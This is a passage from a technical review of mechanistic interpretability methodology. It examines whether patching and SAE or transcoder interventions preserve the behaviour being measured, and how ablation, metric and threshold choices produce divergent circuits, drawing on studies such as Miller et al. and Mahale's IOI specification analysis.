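The low rate in GPT-2 is consistent with the findings of Makelov et al. Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, where Makelov et al. recommend searching because dormant routes are less of a risk there. The problematic direction was in the hidden activations of an MLP layer. It worked by changing what later attention heads attended to, but the downstream test restricts only MLP neurons. For a direction inside an MLP layer, patching the entire layer and removing the disconnected part remain the more relevant checks.

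## Whether the signal survives the measurement

An intervention can remove exactly the intended component and still provide no evidence about it. Signal preservation, as defined in the first section, has three separate conditions, and a run can meet two and fail the third.

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| The unmodified model shows the behaviour, and its scores on the clean and corrupted prompts differ enough | Score both prompts with no intervention |
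| The metric has room to move | Compare the starting score with the metric's limits, then apply a change with a known effect |
| The behaviour survives the apparatus | Repeat both runs with the apparatus in place and nothing else changed |

### A behaviour to explain

A model can have a behaviour on some prompts and lack it on others that look almost the same. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on closing the brackets in short lines of code. All seven were always right when the line needed one or two closing brackets, but every GPT-2 model scored 0% when the line needed four. An average over the whole task would hide this split, so each kind of prompt needs its own score.

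A model that scores 0% on a task can still contain the relevant components. When Rai and colleagues amplified the components they had ranked as most reliable, some models' accuracy rose from 0% to around 100%. An ablation scored by accuracy would have missed these components.

Patching also needs a difference between the two prompts. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, a study of letter counting, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) set a minimum difference. A clean prompt might ask for the number of a's in "apple" and the corrupted one for the number of p's. Their score is the logit of the clean prompt's answer minus the average logit of the two most likely wrong answers. They kept a pair only if the clean score was above 0 and exceeded the corrupted score by more than 0.5.

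The minimum gap matters here because the models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from random guessing, and the Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1" regardless of the prompt. A model with a fixed preference for "1" is right whenever the answer is 1, but that preference gives the same score on both prompts, so the gap is zero and the rule excludes the pair.

The other requirement, a clean score above 0, doesn't guarantee that the model answers correctly. If the right answer has a logit of 2.0 and the wrong ones have 3.0 and 0, which average 1.5, the score is 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the pair can qualify even though the model answers wrongly. This suits Datta and colleagues, who study models that represent the right count internally but fail to output it. A researcher who wants to explain correct answers needs a stricter rule, such as Stöhr and colleagues' requirement that the model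 answer both prompts correctly.

### Room for the score to move

Accuracy was useless at the floor and insensitive near the ceiling in Huang's GPT-2 experiments, but other measures have limits too. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a sanity check in which switching on a feature should have raised an output. The code pushed the feature in the wrong direction, into a range where the model's final step turns every negative number into zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0. Real effects are rarely exactly zero, so such a result is a reason to look for a limit in the metric or a fault in the code.

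Probabilities have a similar problem near 0 and 1. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied an image model that identifies aircraft types. Suppressing one of eight selected SAE features across the whole image lowered the right answer's logit by 0.098 on average, compared with 0.000 for random features. The right answer's probability fell by less than 0.001, and no prediction changed.

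These were the images that activated each feature most strongly, and the model was probably very confident about most of them, so a small fall in the logit would barely change the probability. Recording only probabilities or predictions would have missed the effect. Even in logits, the effect is small compared with the drop of 4.5 from blurring the corresponding region of the image and its surroundings.

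### A behaviour that outlasts the apparatus

To study SAE features, researchers often replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them. The test for the third condition is to make this replacement without changing any features, then rerun the clean and corrupted prompts. The result is the *reconstruction-only baseline*. If the behaviour is missing from this baseline, no later experiment on the features in that setting can explain the behaviour.

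Published checks usually measure something broader. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, use the term *splice cost* for the rise in cross-entropy when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. Cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, so lower is better. *ScopeSAE* (2026) also gives a normalised version:

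*recovered = 1 − (CE(reconstruction) − CE(original)) / (CE(zero) − CE(original))*

Here CE(zero) is the cross-entropy after setting the activations to zero. Removing a whole layer's activations usually ruins the model's predictions, so the denominator is large and the score makes the reconstruction look better than it is. Suppose the cross-entropy is 3.0 in the original model, 3.3 with the reconstruction and 12.0 with zeros. The recovered share is 97%, but the typical probability of the correct token has fallen by about a quarter.

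The share can also exceed 100%. One SAE in *ScopeSAE* lowered the cross-entropy by 0.20 compared with the model's own activations. The resulting predictions were better, but they differed from the original model's, which are the ones a researcher wants to explain. *KL divergence*, which measures how far two sets of predicted probabilities differ, would show this improvement as a departure from the original.

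None of these averages can replace a test on the behaviour itself. Sentences like the IOI prompts are rare in ordinary text, so an SAE could lose the whole behaviour with almost no effect on the average.

### When the gap is too small to divide by

Normalised recovery can mislead even when some of the behaviour survives. In the first section's example, the logit difference was 3.0 on the clean prompt and −1.0 on the corrupted one. Suppose an SAE's reconstruction changes these scores to 0.9 and 0.5, and patching a certain feature adds 0.2 to the corrupted score with or without the reconstruction.

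| | Original activations | Reconstructed activations |
|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Corrupted score | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Gap | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Shift from the patch | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Normalised recovery | 5% | 50% |

The patch has the same effect in both columns, but its recovery is ten times higher in the second because the gap is ten times smaller. A reader who saw only the 50% would mistake a minor feature for a major one. With the reconstruction, the model also prefers "Mary" on both prompts, so it no longer does the task.

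A small gap also makes the recovery very uncertain. If sampling error could shift each gap by 0.3 in either direction, the first recovery could be anywhere from 4.7% to 5.4%, and the second anywhere from 29% to 200%. With slightly more error, the second gap could be zero, which would leave the recovery undefined, or negative, which would reverse its sign.

Averaging can make this worse. If two prompts have the same shift of 0.2 but gaps of 4.0 and 0.4, their recoveries average 27.5%, while the total shift divided by the total gap is 9%. Datta and colleagues weight each recovery by its own size so that many near-zero values don't dilute the strong ones, which would give 46% here. Their minimum gap of 0.5 would exclude the second prompt, but the method still gives more weight to pairs with small gaps among those that remain.

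Papers should therefore report the shift in logits, the raw gaps in the original model and the reconstruction-only baseline, and the uncertainty of both gaps. These figures also show which denominator the authors used. Dividing the shift of 0.2 by the original gap of 4.0 gives the share of the model's behaviour that the feature restored, whereas dividing it by the baseline gap of 0.4 gives the feature's share of what the SAE left intact.

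### Two remedies for reconstruction error

Write x for the original activation, x̂ for its reconstruction and e for the error, x − x̂. A feature contributes its strength z times its direction d to the reconstruction. Researchers usually allow for the error in one of two ways:

- **Adding the error back.** This is the correction described in the previous section. The model runs on x̂ − zd + e, which equals x − zd, and they compare the output with the original model's.
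- **Using a reconstructed baseline.** They run the model on x̂ − zd and compare the output with a run on x̂.

Both methods subtract the same vector, zd, and differ only in their starting point. If the rest of the model were linear, the two would give identical effects.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used both in Gemma-2-2B. For their in-context tasks, they kept only prompts that the unmodified model answered correctly. In one of these tasks, the prompt defines labels for small groups of words, and the model must choose the label that applies to a new list. When they removed nine features of a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, and added the reconstruction error back, accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activation frequency and strength left accuracy at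 93.6% on average. Reconstruction error can't explain the fall, because adding it back without removing any features reproduces the original model exactly.

They switched to a reconstructed baseline to study how one feature's effect varies between prompts. They wanted to keep the reconstruction error out of the measured effect, though adding the error back would also do that. They counted a prompt only if the feature's effect was finite and non-zero, but this does not ensure that the model still answers correctly with the reconstruction in place.

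Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, kept the error term in every intervention. Across four model–SAE pairs, they used the original model's gradients to predict whether removing a feature would raise or lower the log-probability of the answer. Among removals that had an effect, these predictions had the right sign in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for predictions from a linear fit between feature activation and output. Keeping the error term makes it possible to compare the gradient predictions with the ablation results, because the ablation then starts from the same state in which they computed the gradients.

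### What the remedies leave out

Adding the SAE's error back preserves the model's behaviour but does not explain where it comes from. Suppose an activation differs by 10 units between the clean and corrupted prompts, and the SAE's features capture 1 unit while the error carries the other 9. Removing every feature would leave nine tenths of the difference in place. The features would correctly appear unimportant, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the layer does not carry the signal.

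The perfect baseline is also not evidence that the SAE is good, because adding the error term back would restore the original activation even for an untrained SAE. Patching only the error term from the clean run into the corrupted run is a direct check, and the resulting recovery estimates how much of the signal the features missed.

A reconstructed baseline drops the error from both runs. In the same example, the model would lose 9 units, and the experiment would measure how the features contribute to the remaining 1. The result may be accurate for that damaged model but wrong for the original. Sharma measured the drop of 0.098 from this kind of baseline, using an SAE that explained 99.78% of the variance in the activations. The high figure makes serious damage less likely, but it does not measure the model's behaviour.

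Neither remedy helps when the effect comes from how the SAE happened to divide the activation. In many language models, a few extremely large activations put most of the variance along a single direction. Delisle and Tan found that SAEs often rebuild this direction from several features that each point partly in other directions. Those other components cancel when all the features are active, so removing one feature leaves the rest uncancelled and damages the model.

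This made some features look far more important than they were. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features with the largest effects had no close counterpart in a second SAE trained from a different random start. In four models, including GPT-2, Delisle and Tan reproduced 88–100% of the damage by removing only the stray part of each top feature and keeping its contribution to the main direction. They measured all these effects from a reconstructed baseline, but with the error added back, removing a feature would still subtract the same vector and upset the same balance. To solve the problem, they removed the main direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards. In affected models, the share of top features with a counterpart in another run then rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

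### Replacing the computation as well

Transcoders replace a model's MLP layers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) separates *reconstruction*, how closely a transcoder's output matches the MLP's, from *replacement*, how closely the whole model's predictions match the original's once transcoders are in place. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a "replacement score" of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, but *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* counts that score as a measure of reconstruction, so it does not mean that the model keeps 80% of its behaviour.

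In a *cross-layer transcoder*, each feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and every later one. Researchers use it to build two kinds of replacement model. A full replacement model uses only the transcoder's outputs. A local replacement model is built for a single prompt and matches the original model exactly on that prompt, because it fixes the original attention patterns and adds error corrections at every layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a full replacement model's top prediction agrees with the original's on only about 50% of prompts from the Pile, a large text collection. The local model's exact match therefore depends heavily on the corrections.

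Errors build up when researchers insert SAEs at several layers, because the later SAEs receive activations that the earlier ones have already altered, as *ReSAE* (2026) points out. A good result for one layer therefore doesn't justify replacing them all. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image model stayed close to its normal performance when transcoders replaced only late layers, but got worse when they replaced every layer at all positions.

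Another problem is that fixed corrections are exact only for the run that produced them. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) shows how this can distort an intervention when a second SAE comes later in the model. Suppose an activation at the second SAE is 10.0, which the SAE reconstructs as 9.8, leaving an error of 0.2. A change to an earlier feature moves the activation to 11.0. A different feature is now among the strongest, and the reconstruction jumps to 11.3, so the true error is −0.3. Adding the old error of 0.2 to the new reconstruction gives 11.5, a change of 1.5 instead of 1.0.

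Li tested this on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model, using two methods to predict the second SAE's features after an intervention. The first allowed new features to become active, while the second allowed only features that were already active to change. The first predicted the features far more accurately on ordinary text. When the intervention removed a feature, its median relative error was 0.121, compared with 0.739 for the second. But when Li wrote the predicted features back into the model with the old error term, the first method was worse at predicting the change in logit difference. Its average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the second method and 0.237 for predicting no change.

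Li attributes this to holding the error term fixed, since its change normally cancels most of the jump when features switch on and off. The experiment covers one task and one pair of SAEs, so the size of the problem elsewhere is unknown. But local replacement models also hold their error terms fixed, so a perfect match before an intervention doesn't guarantee accuracy after it.

Checking the replacement model is most useful when an analysis finds nothing. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found no circuit for extracting information in the smallest of four models, and poor transcoders could have been the reason. The paper dismisses this explanation because the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 98.7% of tokens. That agreement rules out a gross failure of the third condition, but it doesn't show that the replacement computes its predictions the same way as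 the original, so a circuit could still exist in a form that the transcoders failed to capture.

### Reconstruction, behaviour and features

Explained variance is the most common measure of an SAE, and a dominant direction can inflate it. For Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan trained SAEs that explained 99.96% of the variance. Almost all of that variance lay along one direction, and 33% of the variance outside it remained unexplained. If w is the dominant direction's share of the variance and the SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, then

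*unexplained share outside the direction ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w)*

In this model, 1 − w was about 1/890, so the error in everything else was about 890 times the headline figure.

A more balanced measure of reconstruction would still not show whether the features are useful for explaining behaviour. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at the same point in Gemma-3 1B and measured how often the features' effects, taken together, implied the wrong direction of change in the output. The rank correlation between reconstruction error and the rate of these mistakes was −0.013 on IOI, −0.080 on copying and −0.114 on subject–verb agreement. If reconstruction were a good guide, the correlations would be clearly positive.

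The hardest question is whether an SAE has found the features that the model uses. Nobody has a list of them for a real model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and level of sparsity. In the setting where all features were equally common, the widely used BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a close match in it. A close match meant a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the same direction and 0 is perpendicular.

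Two other types of SAE did about as badly, but a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features, which serves as a positive control by showing that the features were recoverable from the data. In a more realistic setting, where some features were much rarer than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common, so a circuit that depended on a rare feature would be easy to miss.

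Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs trained on real activations with versions that had parts held at or near random values. One version was constrained to keep every feature's direction within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its random starting direction. In Gemma-2-2B it explained 0.79 of the variance, compared with 0.85 for a normal SAE. On a test of changing one fact about a city while leaving others unchanged, it scored 0.73 and the normal SAE scored 0.72. When its reconstructions replaced the model's activations, predictions worsened about as much as they did with a normally trained SAE of an older type.

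These baselines are less random than they sound. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have 36% of its squared length in a learned direction. SAEs with completely random directions scored lower on the fact-editing test, at 0.55 to 0.59. Normal SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons across the probing and editing tests, so saying the baselines "match" them is too strong. But Korznikov and colleagues need only the weaker claim that a test is poor evidence of learned features if SAEs held near random directions can do almost as well on it.

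Good reconstruction, preserved behaviour and recovered features are therefore three different results. The SAEs for Qwen explained nearly all the variance overall but missed a third of the variance outside one direction. The SAEs constrained to stay near random directions preserved much of the model's behaviour, though they had little freedom to learn its features. Preserved behaviour may be enough for someone who wants to steer a model, but a claim that the model computes its answer with a particular feature also needs evidence for that feature.

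### A test on a known circuit

Another test is to use a real circuit that researchers have already described by other means. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies a cross-layer transcoder to GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien showed in 2023 that certain MLP neurons together lower the scores of earlier years and raise those of later ones. The task suits transcoders because so much of the computation happens in MLP layers.

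Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a transcoder with 589,824 features, of which about 79 were active at a time. Its token accuracy was 59%, presumably the share of tokens on which the full replacement model's top prediction was right. That figure comes from general text, so it doesn't show whether the full replacement model can still do the greater-than task. The analysis used a local replacement model, which keeps the original MLP outputs. This preserves the behaviour, but the error terms can then carry any part of the calculation that the features missed.

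Goodfire used the single prompt above to select the 16 features that most strongly influenced each of the ten highest-scoring outputs. It then varied the starting year across about 100 prompts and calculated which answers each feature favoured. Several of the most influential features raised the scores of later years and lowered those of earlier ones, much as the known neurons do. These features also tended to be active just before large numbers in ordinary text.

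Other results did not fit the known circuit. One of the top features favoured years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would support 62 even after 1790. Another affected the answer only when the starting year was 11, the same year as in the selection prompt. A feature that ranked 14th out of 137 favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Features for even numbers and for multiples of five had no clear counterpart in the earlier account.

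Selecting features with a single prompt probably explains some of this, because it favours any feature that happens to respond to 11. Goodfire acknowledges the problem and suggests combining scores from many prompts. It also notes that its calculation treats each feature in isolation, using a method that researchers had validated only on ordinary transformer components. The transcoder may also have split the model's computation into different pieces than the model uses.

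The replication can't distinguish between these explanations, because it calculated the features' contributions without removing any of them from GPT-2. Repeating the selection with many starting years would test the first explanation. Running the same prompts through the full replacement model would show whether the features can do the task without the error terms. If the preference for later years disappeared in that model, the features would not be a complete account of the circuit, even if each one looked sensible.

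## How analysts' choices change the circuit

Careful analysts can end up with different circuits for the same model and task if they choose different ablations, metrics and thresholds. This can happen even when every intervention is correct and preserves the behaviour.

### Six choices behind one percentage

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that define how researchers ablate a circuit. The last column shows the choices behind the 87% faithfulness that Wang and colleagues reported for their IOI circuit.

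| Choice | Options | Choice behind the 87% |
|---|---|---|
| How finely to divide the model | Heads and MLP layers, neurons, SAE features | Heads |
| What to ablate | Components, the edges between them, or whole paths from input to output | Components |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, noise, or a value from another prompt | Mean |
| Token positions | All, or only particular ones | Particular ones |
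| Direction | Destroy the signal in a clean run, or restore it in a corrupted one | Destroy |
| Where to intervene | On the circuit, or on everything outside it | Everything outside |

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, and no two of them had made the same six choices.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of heads with particular edges between them, but they tested it by ablating the heads outside it. That leaves every edge between two circuit heads working, including edges that are not in the circuit. When Miller and colleagues ablated all the edges outside the circuit, the median score rose to well over 100%, so the additional edges must have been lowering the score on balance. A score above 100% means that the isolated circuit's output favors the right name by a larger margin than the whole model's does. The circuit is supposed to reproduce the model,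 so this is not an improvement on 87%. The edge-ablation score is still the more relevant one, because only edge ablation tests the circuit that Wang and colleagues described.

The error can also go the other way. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied circuits for copying a sequence of words in five Pythia models, and tested the edges shared by the circuits from all their input conditions. With only those edges working, accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across the models. When they kept every outgoing edge of the same components, it ranged from 0.51 to 0.99. The additional edges raised the score here, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of test into the other.

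Smaller details also changed the IOI score. It fell when Miller and colleagues took replacement values from individual prompts instead of an average, and when they ablated at every token position. It rose when they averaged over more reference prompts, and it was higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence. Scores for single prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100% can therefore come from a circuit that scores far above 100% on some prompts and far below it on others.

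Replacement values can also add information. A circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays scored 0% under resample ablation, although guessing would be right 33% of the time. It scored below chance because every replacement value came from an athlete in a different sport, which pushed the model towards that sport.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program instead of trained. At each position in a string, it computes the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which erases the position information, but not under resample ablation, which replaces it with an identical copy.

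Conmy and colleagues tested three search algorithms that relied on resample ablation against a reference circuit found with zero ablation, and none fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues changed the reference circuit to match the algorithms' ablation method and adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly. Most of the earlier shortfall came from the mismatch in ablation methods rather than from weaknesses in the algorithms.

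### Two measures of disagreement

The *Jaccard overlap* of two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two together. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. The *flip rate* compares the conclusions that analysts draw from the circuits. It is the probability that two different specifications, chosen at random, lead to different statements about the model:

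*flip rate = 1 − (sum over statements of n(n − 1)) / (N(N − 1))*

Here n is the number of specifications that lead to a given statement, and N is the total number of specifications. Suppose four specifications give these results:

| Specification | Edges in the circuit | Statement about the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c | It sits in early layers |
| 2 | b, c, d | It sits in early layers |
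| 3 | c, e | It sits in early layers |
| 4 | f, g | It sits in late layers |

Circuits 1 and 2 share two of four distinct edges, an overlap of 0.5. Circuit 3 shares one of four distinct edges with each of them, an overlap of 0.25. Circuit 4 has an overlap of 0 with all the others. The median overlap over the six pairs is 0.125. Three of the six pairs lead to different statements, so the flip rate is 1 − (3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (4 × 3) = 0.5. Two circuits can have little overlap and still lead to the same statement, as circuits 1 and 3 do.

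### One task, 15,840 specifications

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured both quantities on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The motive was the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Such a document is of little use if a second competent analyst would have written an incompatible one.

The study varied seven choices: the search objective, the type of ablation, the kind of corrupted prompt, the metric, the threshold for a circuit, the prompt variant and the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance. The study used the library that Miller and colleagues had released. One of the library's seven search objectives crashed on every run, which left 15,840 specifications.

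Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 selected a circuit from the model's 32,491 edges. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement that gave the layers where the circuit was concentrated (early, middle or late) and its size class (sparse, moderate or distributed).

Pairs of those specifications led to different statements 73.2% of the time, and the median Jaccard overlap between two circuits was 4%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the specifications, and the next, "late layers, sparse", from 28.5%. Mahale proposes that a provider should file a statement only if enough specifications agree on it, and even the most lenient standard in the study requires 80% agreement.

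The flip rate stayed high when only one choice was standardised. It was 59.4% with the metric fixed and above 70% with any one of the other six choices fixed. Changing the random seed made almost no difference, so an analyst who only repeated the search with new seeds would greatly underestimate the disagreement.

### The specifications that found no circuit

The other 8,279 specifications, 52.3% of the total, produced nothing because no circuit met the threshold. These failures were very uneven:

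| Metric | Specifications without a circuit | Share of the surviving pool |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.3% | 52% |
| KL divergence | 63.0% | 19% |
| Logit difference | 67.9% | 17% |
| Sufficiency | 77.9% | 12% |

Each metric started with a quarter of the specifications by design, but comprehensiveness made up more than half of those that survived. Researchers usually define comprehensiveness as how much the output changes when they remove the circuit, whereas sufficiency tests the circuit alone. Comprehensiveness probably survived more often because removing a few edges can easily damage a model, while a few edges can rarely perform the task on their own. The surviving pool therefore favours circuits whose removal does harm over circuits that can perform the task. Mahale published the failure rates but did not reweight the pool, so the 73.2% applies to this particular mixture of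 specifications.

### How circuit size distorts the comparison

The threshold rule also determined each circuit's size, with ten possible sizes from 10 to 10,000 edges. A third of the circuits had 10 edges, and 27% had 10,000 edges, nearly a third of all the edges in the model.

Such different sizes limit how much two circuits can overlap. If a circuit of 10 edges lies entirely inside one of 10,000, their Jaccard overlap is 0.1%. The size counts that Mahale reports imply that in 47% of all pairs, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other, so their overlap could not exceed 4% even if the larger contained the smaller. The median overlap of 4% is therefore weak evidence that the circuits from different specifications were unrelated parts of the model.

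Size also explains much of the conflict between early and late layers. About 84% of the distributed circuits were concentrated in early layers, and 74% of the sparse ones in late layers. The two most common statements, which Mahale says contradict each other, could both be right if a strict selection keeps only the last steps before the output and a loose one includes most of the processing that leads up to them. Every circuit of 10,000 edges led to the statement "early layers, distributed", so about two thirds of the support for that statement came from circuits that leave out little of the model.

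When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to an average of 27.5%. The rate was zero for the two largest sizes and between 34% and 58% for each of the others. Differences in size cannot explain why two specifications that both select 10 edges still lead to different statements 45% of the time.

The comparison with random circuits shows how misleading the pooled figures can be. For each circuit, Mahale drew the same number of edges at random and ran them through the same program. Over the whole pool, the random circuits had a lower flip rate (67.7%) than the real ones (73.2%), which would suggest that picking edges at random works better than searching for a circuit. At equal size the order reversed, with 42.3% for random circuits and 27.5% for real ones.

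The reversal comes from the large circuits. A random draw of 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 heads and MLP layers, so it always leads to the same statement. This agreement makes random circuits look more stable in the pooled figure. Real circuits of 1,000 or 2,000 edges are more selective, and their statements still vary. Among circuits of 10 edges, where a random draw can land anywhere in the model, the flip rate was 73% for random circuits and 45% for real ones. The search finds some information about the model, but not enough to make the statement reliable.

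### Tied heads and different objects

The way researchers compare two circuits can create agreement between them or hide it. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. In each model, they ranked the attention heads by how many of the circuit's connections passed through them and took the top ten.

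Many heads had equal scores, so the overlap between the two lists depended heavily on how the code broke ties. On proofs that both models solved, taking tied heads in numerical order gave an average Jaccard overlap of 0.666, which would suggest that the models share most of their important heads. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, with the same circuits and scores, the overlap fell to 0.028. Numerical order raises the overlap because it favors the same heads in both models. If all 1,024 heads in each model had the same score, numerical order would produce two identical lists, while random choice would give an overlap of about 0.005.

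They also grouped the edges by layer and type and compared the groups. The top ten groups overlapped by 0.163. This was just significantly higher than the 0.126 from uniform random selection (p = 0.04), but not significantly higher than the 0.155 from random selection that favoured high-scoring groups (p = 0.32). Whether the models share more structure than chance would produce therefore depends here on how chance is defined. Even a high overlap can mean little without such a baseline. Repeated searches in a single model overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but random selections of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77 in the sparse model.

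The kind of circuit an analyst extracts can also change how training methods rank. Sheng and Fu extracted three objects from each model: a compact "core circuit" that preserves the right prediction, a wider graph that includes supporting components, and a "pruning graph", the smallest graph they tested that kept the loss below a limit. They then ranked three training methods by the size of their circuits. The method that moved gradually from simple to combined proofs produced the smallest core circuits. But training on combined proofs alone produced the smallest pruning graphs at every loss limit, and the gradual method produced the largest at the strictest limit.

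That last ranking is doubtful because only 30% of the searches met the strictest limit. When a search failed, the code used the candidate with the lowest loss, which kept the pool complete but included circuits that failed the stated test. Mahale instead dropped specifications that missed the threshold, which changed the makeup of the pool. Readers need to know the failure rate in both cases.

### Different circuits, one mechanism?

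If two specifications select different edges, the model might use different mechanisms, or the search might have found different parts of a single mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue for a single mechanism. They held the task and analysis fixed and varied how common the prompts' words were in the training data. Circuits from different word-frequency bands had average overlaps between 0.37 and 0.76, depending on the model, but circuits from repeated searches within one band overlapped only slightly more.

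They present three main pieces of evidence that the differences between bands do not matter:

- **Transfer.** They took edges that appeared in only one band's circuit and added them to the edges common to all bands. This improved accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on the edges' own band.
- **Shared edges.** In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five input conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's performance.
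- **Swapped activations.** When they copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another, those models gave the answer from the source prompt at least 94% of the time, just as they did within a band.

Mahale tested this explanation on the IOI circuits by checking whether two circuits got the same prompts right. They agreed on 60% of prompts, but circuits that are right equally often will agree on many prompts by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

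*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The IOI circuits had a kappa of 0.015, and Mahale concludes that they are not interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

This conclusion is too strong, because many of the circuits barely performed the task. Average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95%, depending on circuit size. If a circuit counts as right whenever it ranks the correct name above the other one, 51% is about chance, and the full model scores 99.3%. Two circuits performing at chance will have a kappa near zero whatever edges they contain. The ablation removed the signal in these pairs, so they are not evidence either way about mechanisms.

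Kappa is uninformative for a different reason when accuracy is high. Two circuits that are each right on 95% of prompts, with unrelated errors, agree on about 90.5% of prompts and have a kappa of 0. They could be the same mechanism with different noise from the ablation. In the four larger models, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that pairs of their circuits agreed on 78–93% of prompts, yet kappa was near zero for circuits from the same band and 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands. If a low kappa proved that mechanisms differ, repeated searches with the same settings on the same kind of input would also have found different mechanisms.

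The evidence for a single mechanism is also incomplete. The copying rule is the same in every band, so any circuit that can copy should transfer between bands, whatever mechanism it uses. High transfer therefore shows only that the circuits are not specialised for common or rare words. The swapped activations come from the full model, so they show that the model represents the answer the same way across bands, but they do not compare the circuits.

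Bayat Makou and colleagues included a positive control. They trained small transformers either to copy a word from the prompt or to recall a memorised pairing, depending on the first token. In the six models where separate ablations confirmed that these two rules used different components, circuits for one rule did not transfer to the other. But the rules give different answers, so the control does not show that the tests could distinguish two mechanisms that reach the same answer, which is the possibility in dispute.

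Bayat Makou and colleagues' result on shared edges is better evidence, because it suggests that the edges that differ between circuits are mostly optional. Mahale has no comparable test. Mahale also varied the ablation, while Bayat Makou and colleagues used one ablation for every search. If the ablation partly defines the task, as Miller and colleagues argue, circuits from different ablations may differ because the tasks differ. Both findings could therefore be correct for the circuits each study examined.

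An experiment to decide between them would need circuits for one task from many specifications, all of similar size and all able to perform the task under the same ablation. Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160m, one of the five models in the copying study, so that model would be a natural choice for combining the two methods. Comparing the circuits' logit differences on each prompt would be far more informative than comparing only whether their answers are right. Repeating the search under a single specification would show how much of the disagreement comes from noise.

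If circuits from different specifications disagreed no more than those repeats did, and the edges they shared could do the task, the evidence would favour one mechanism. If they disagreed much more than the repeats did, and the shared edges could not do the task, the circuits would be doing different things. The next section considers shared edges as a remedy for unstable circuits.

Redundancy would need a separate test. Researchers could remove the edges unique to one circuit from the full model, check whether the other circuit still worked, then swap the circuits and repeat the test. If each circuit still worked without the other's unique edges, the model would contain two routes to the same answer. Exhaustive searches of toy networks have found several valid circuits for one behaviour, as a later section explains, so researchers would have no more reason to call one route "the" circuit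 than the other.

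## Building a consensus set of components or prompts

Analysts who get different circuits for the same behaviour can build a consensus set from the edges that most or all of the circuits share. This set is a hypothesis about how the model works, whereas a consensus set of prompts determines which cases the results cover.

### How CIRCUS measures agreement

*CIRCUS*, a method by Swapnil Parekh, begins with an *attribution graph* for a single prompt. The graph's nodes include the features of a cross-layer transcoder, and its edges estimate how strongly one node directly affects another. The full graph is too large to read, so analysts prune it with one threshold for nodes and another for edges. Parekh prunes the same graph with several pairs of thresholds and calls each result a *view*. The stability score of an edge e is the share of views that contain it:

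*s(e) = (number of views that contain e) / (total number of views)*

The consensus circuit keeps every edge whose score is at least τ, a threshold that the analyst chooses. Strict consensus sets τ to 1. The scores also sort the edges into three tiers:

- **Core:** edges in every view.
- **Contingent:** edges in at least half of the views but not all, which may be alternative routes.
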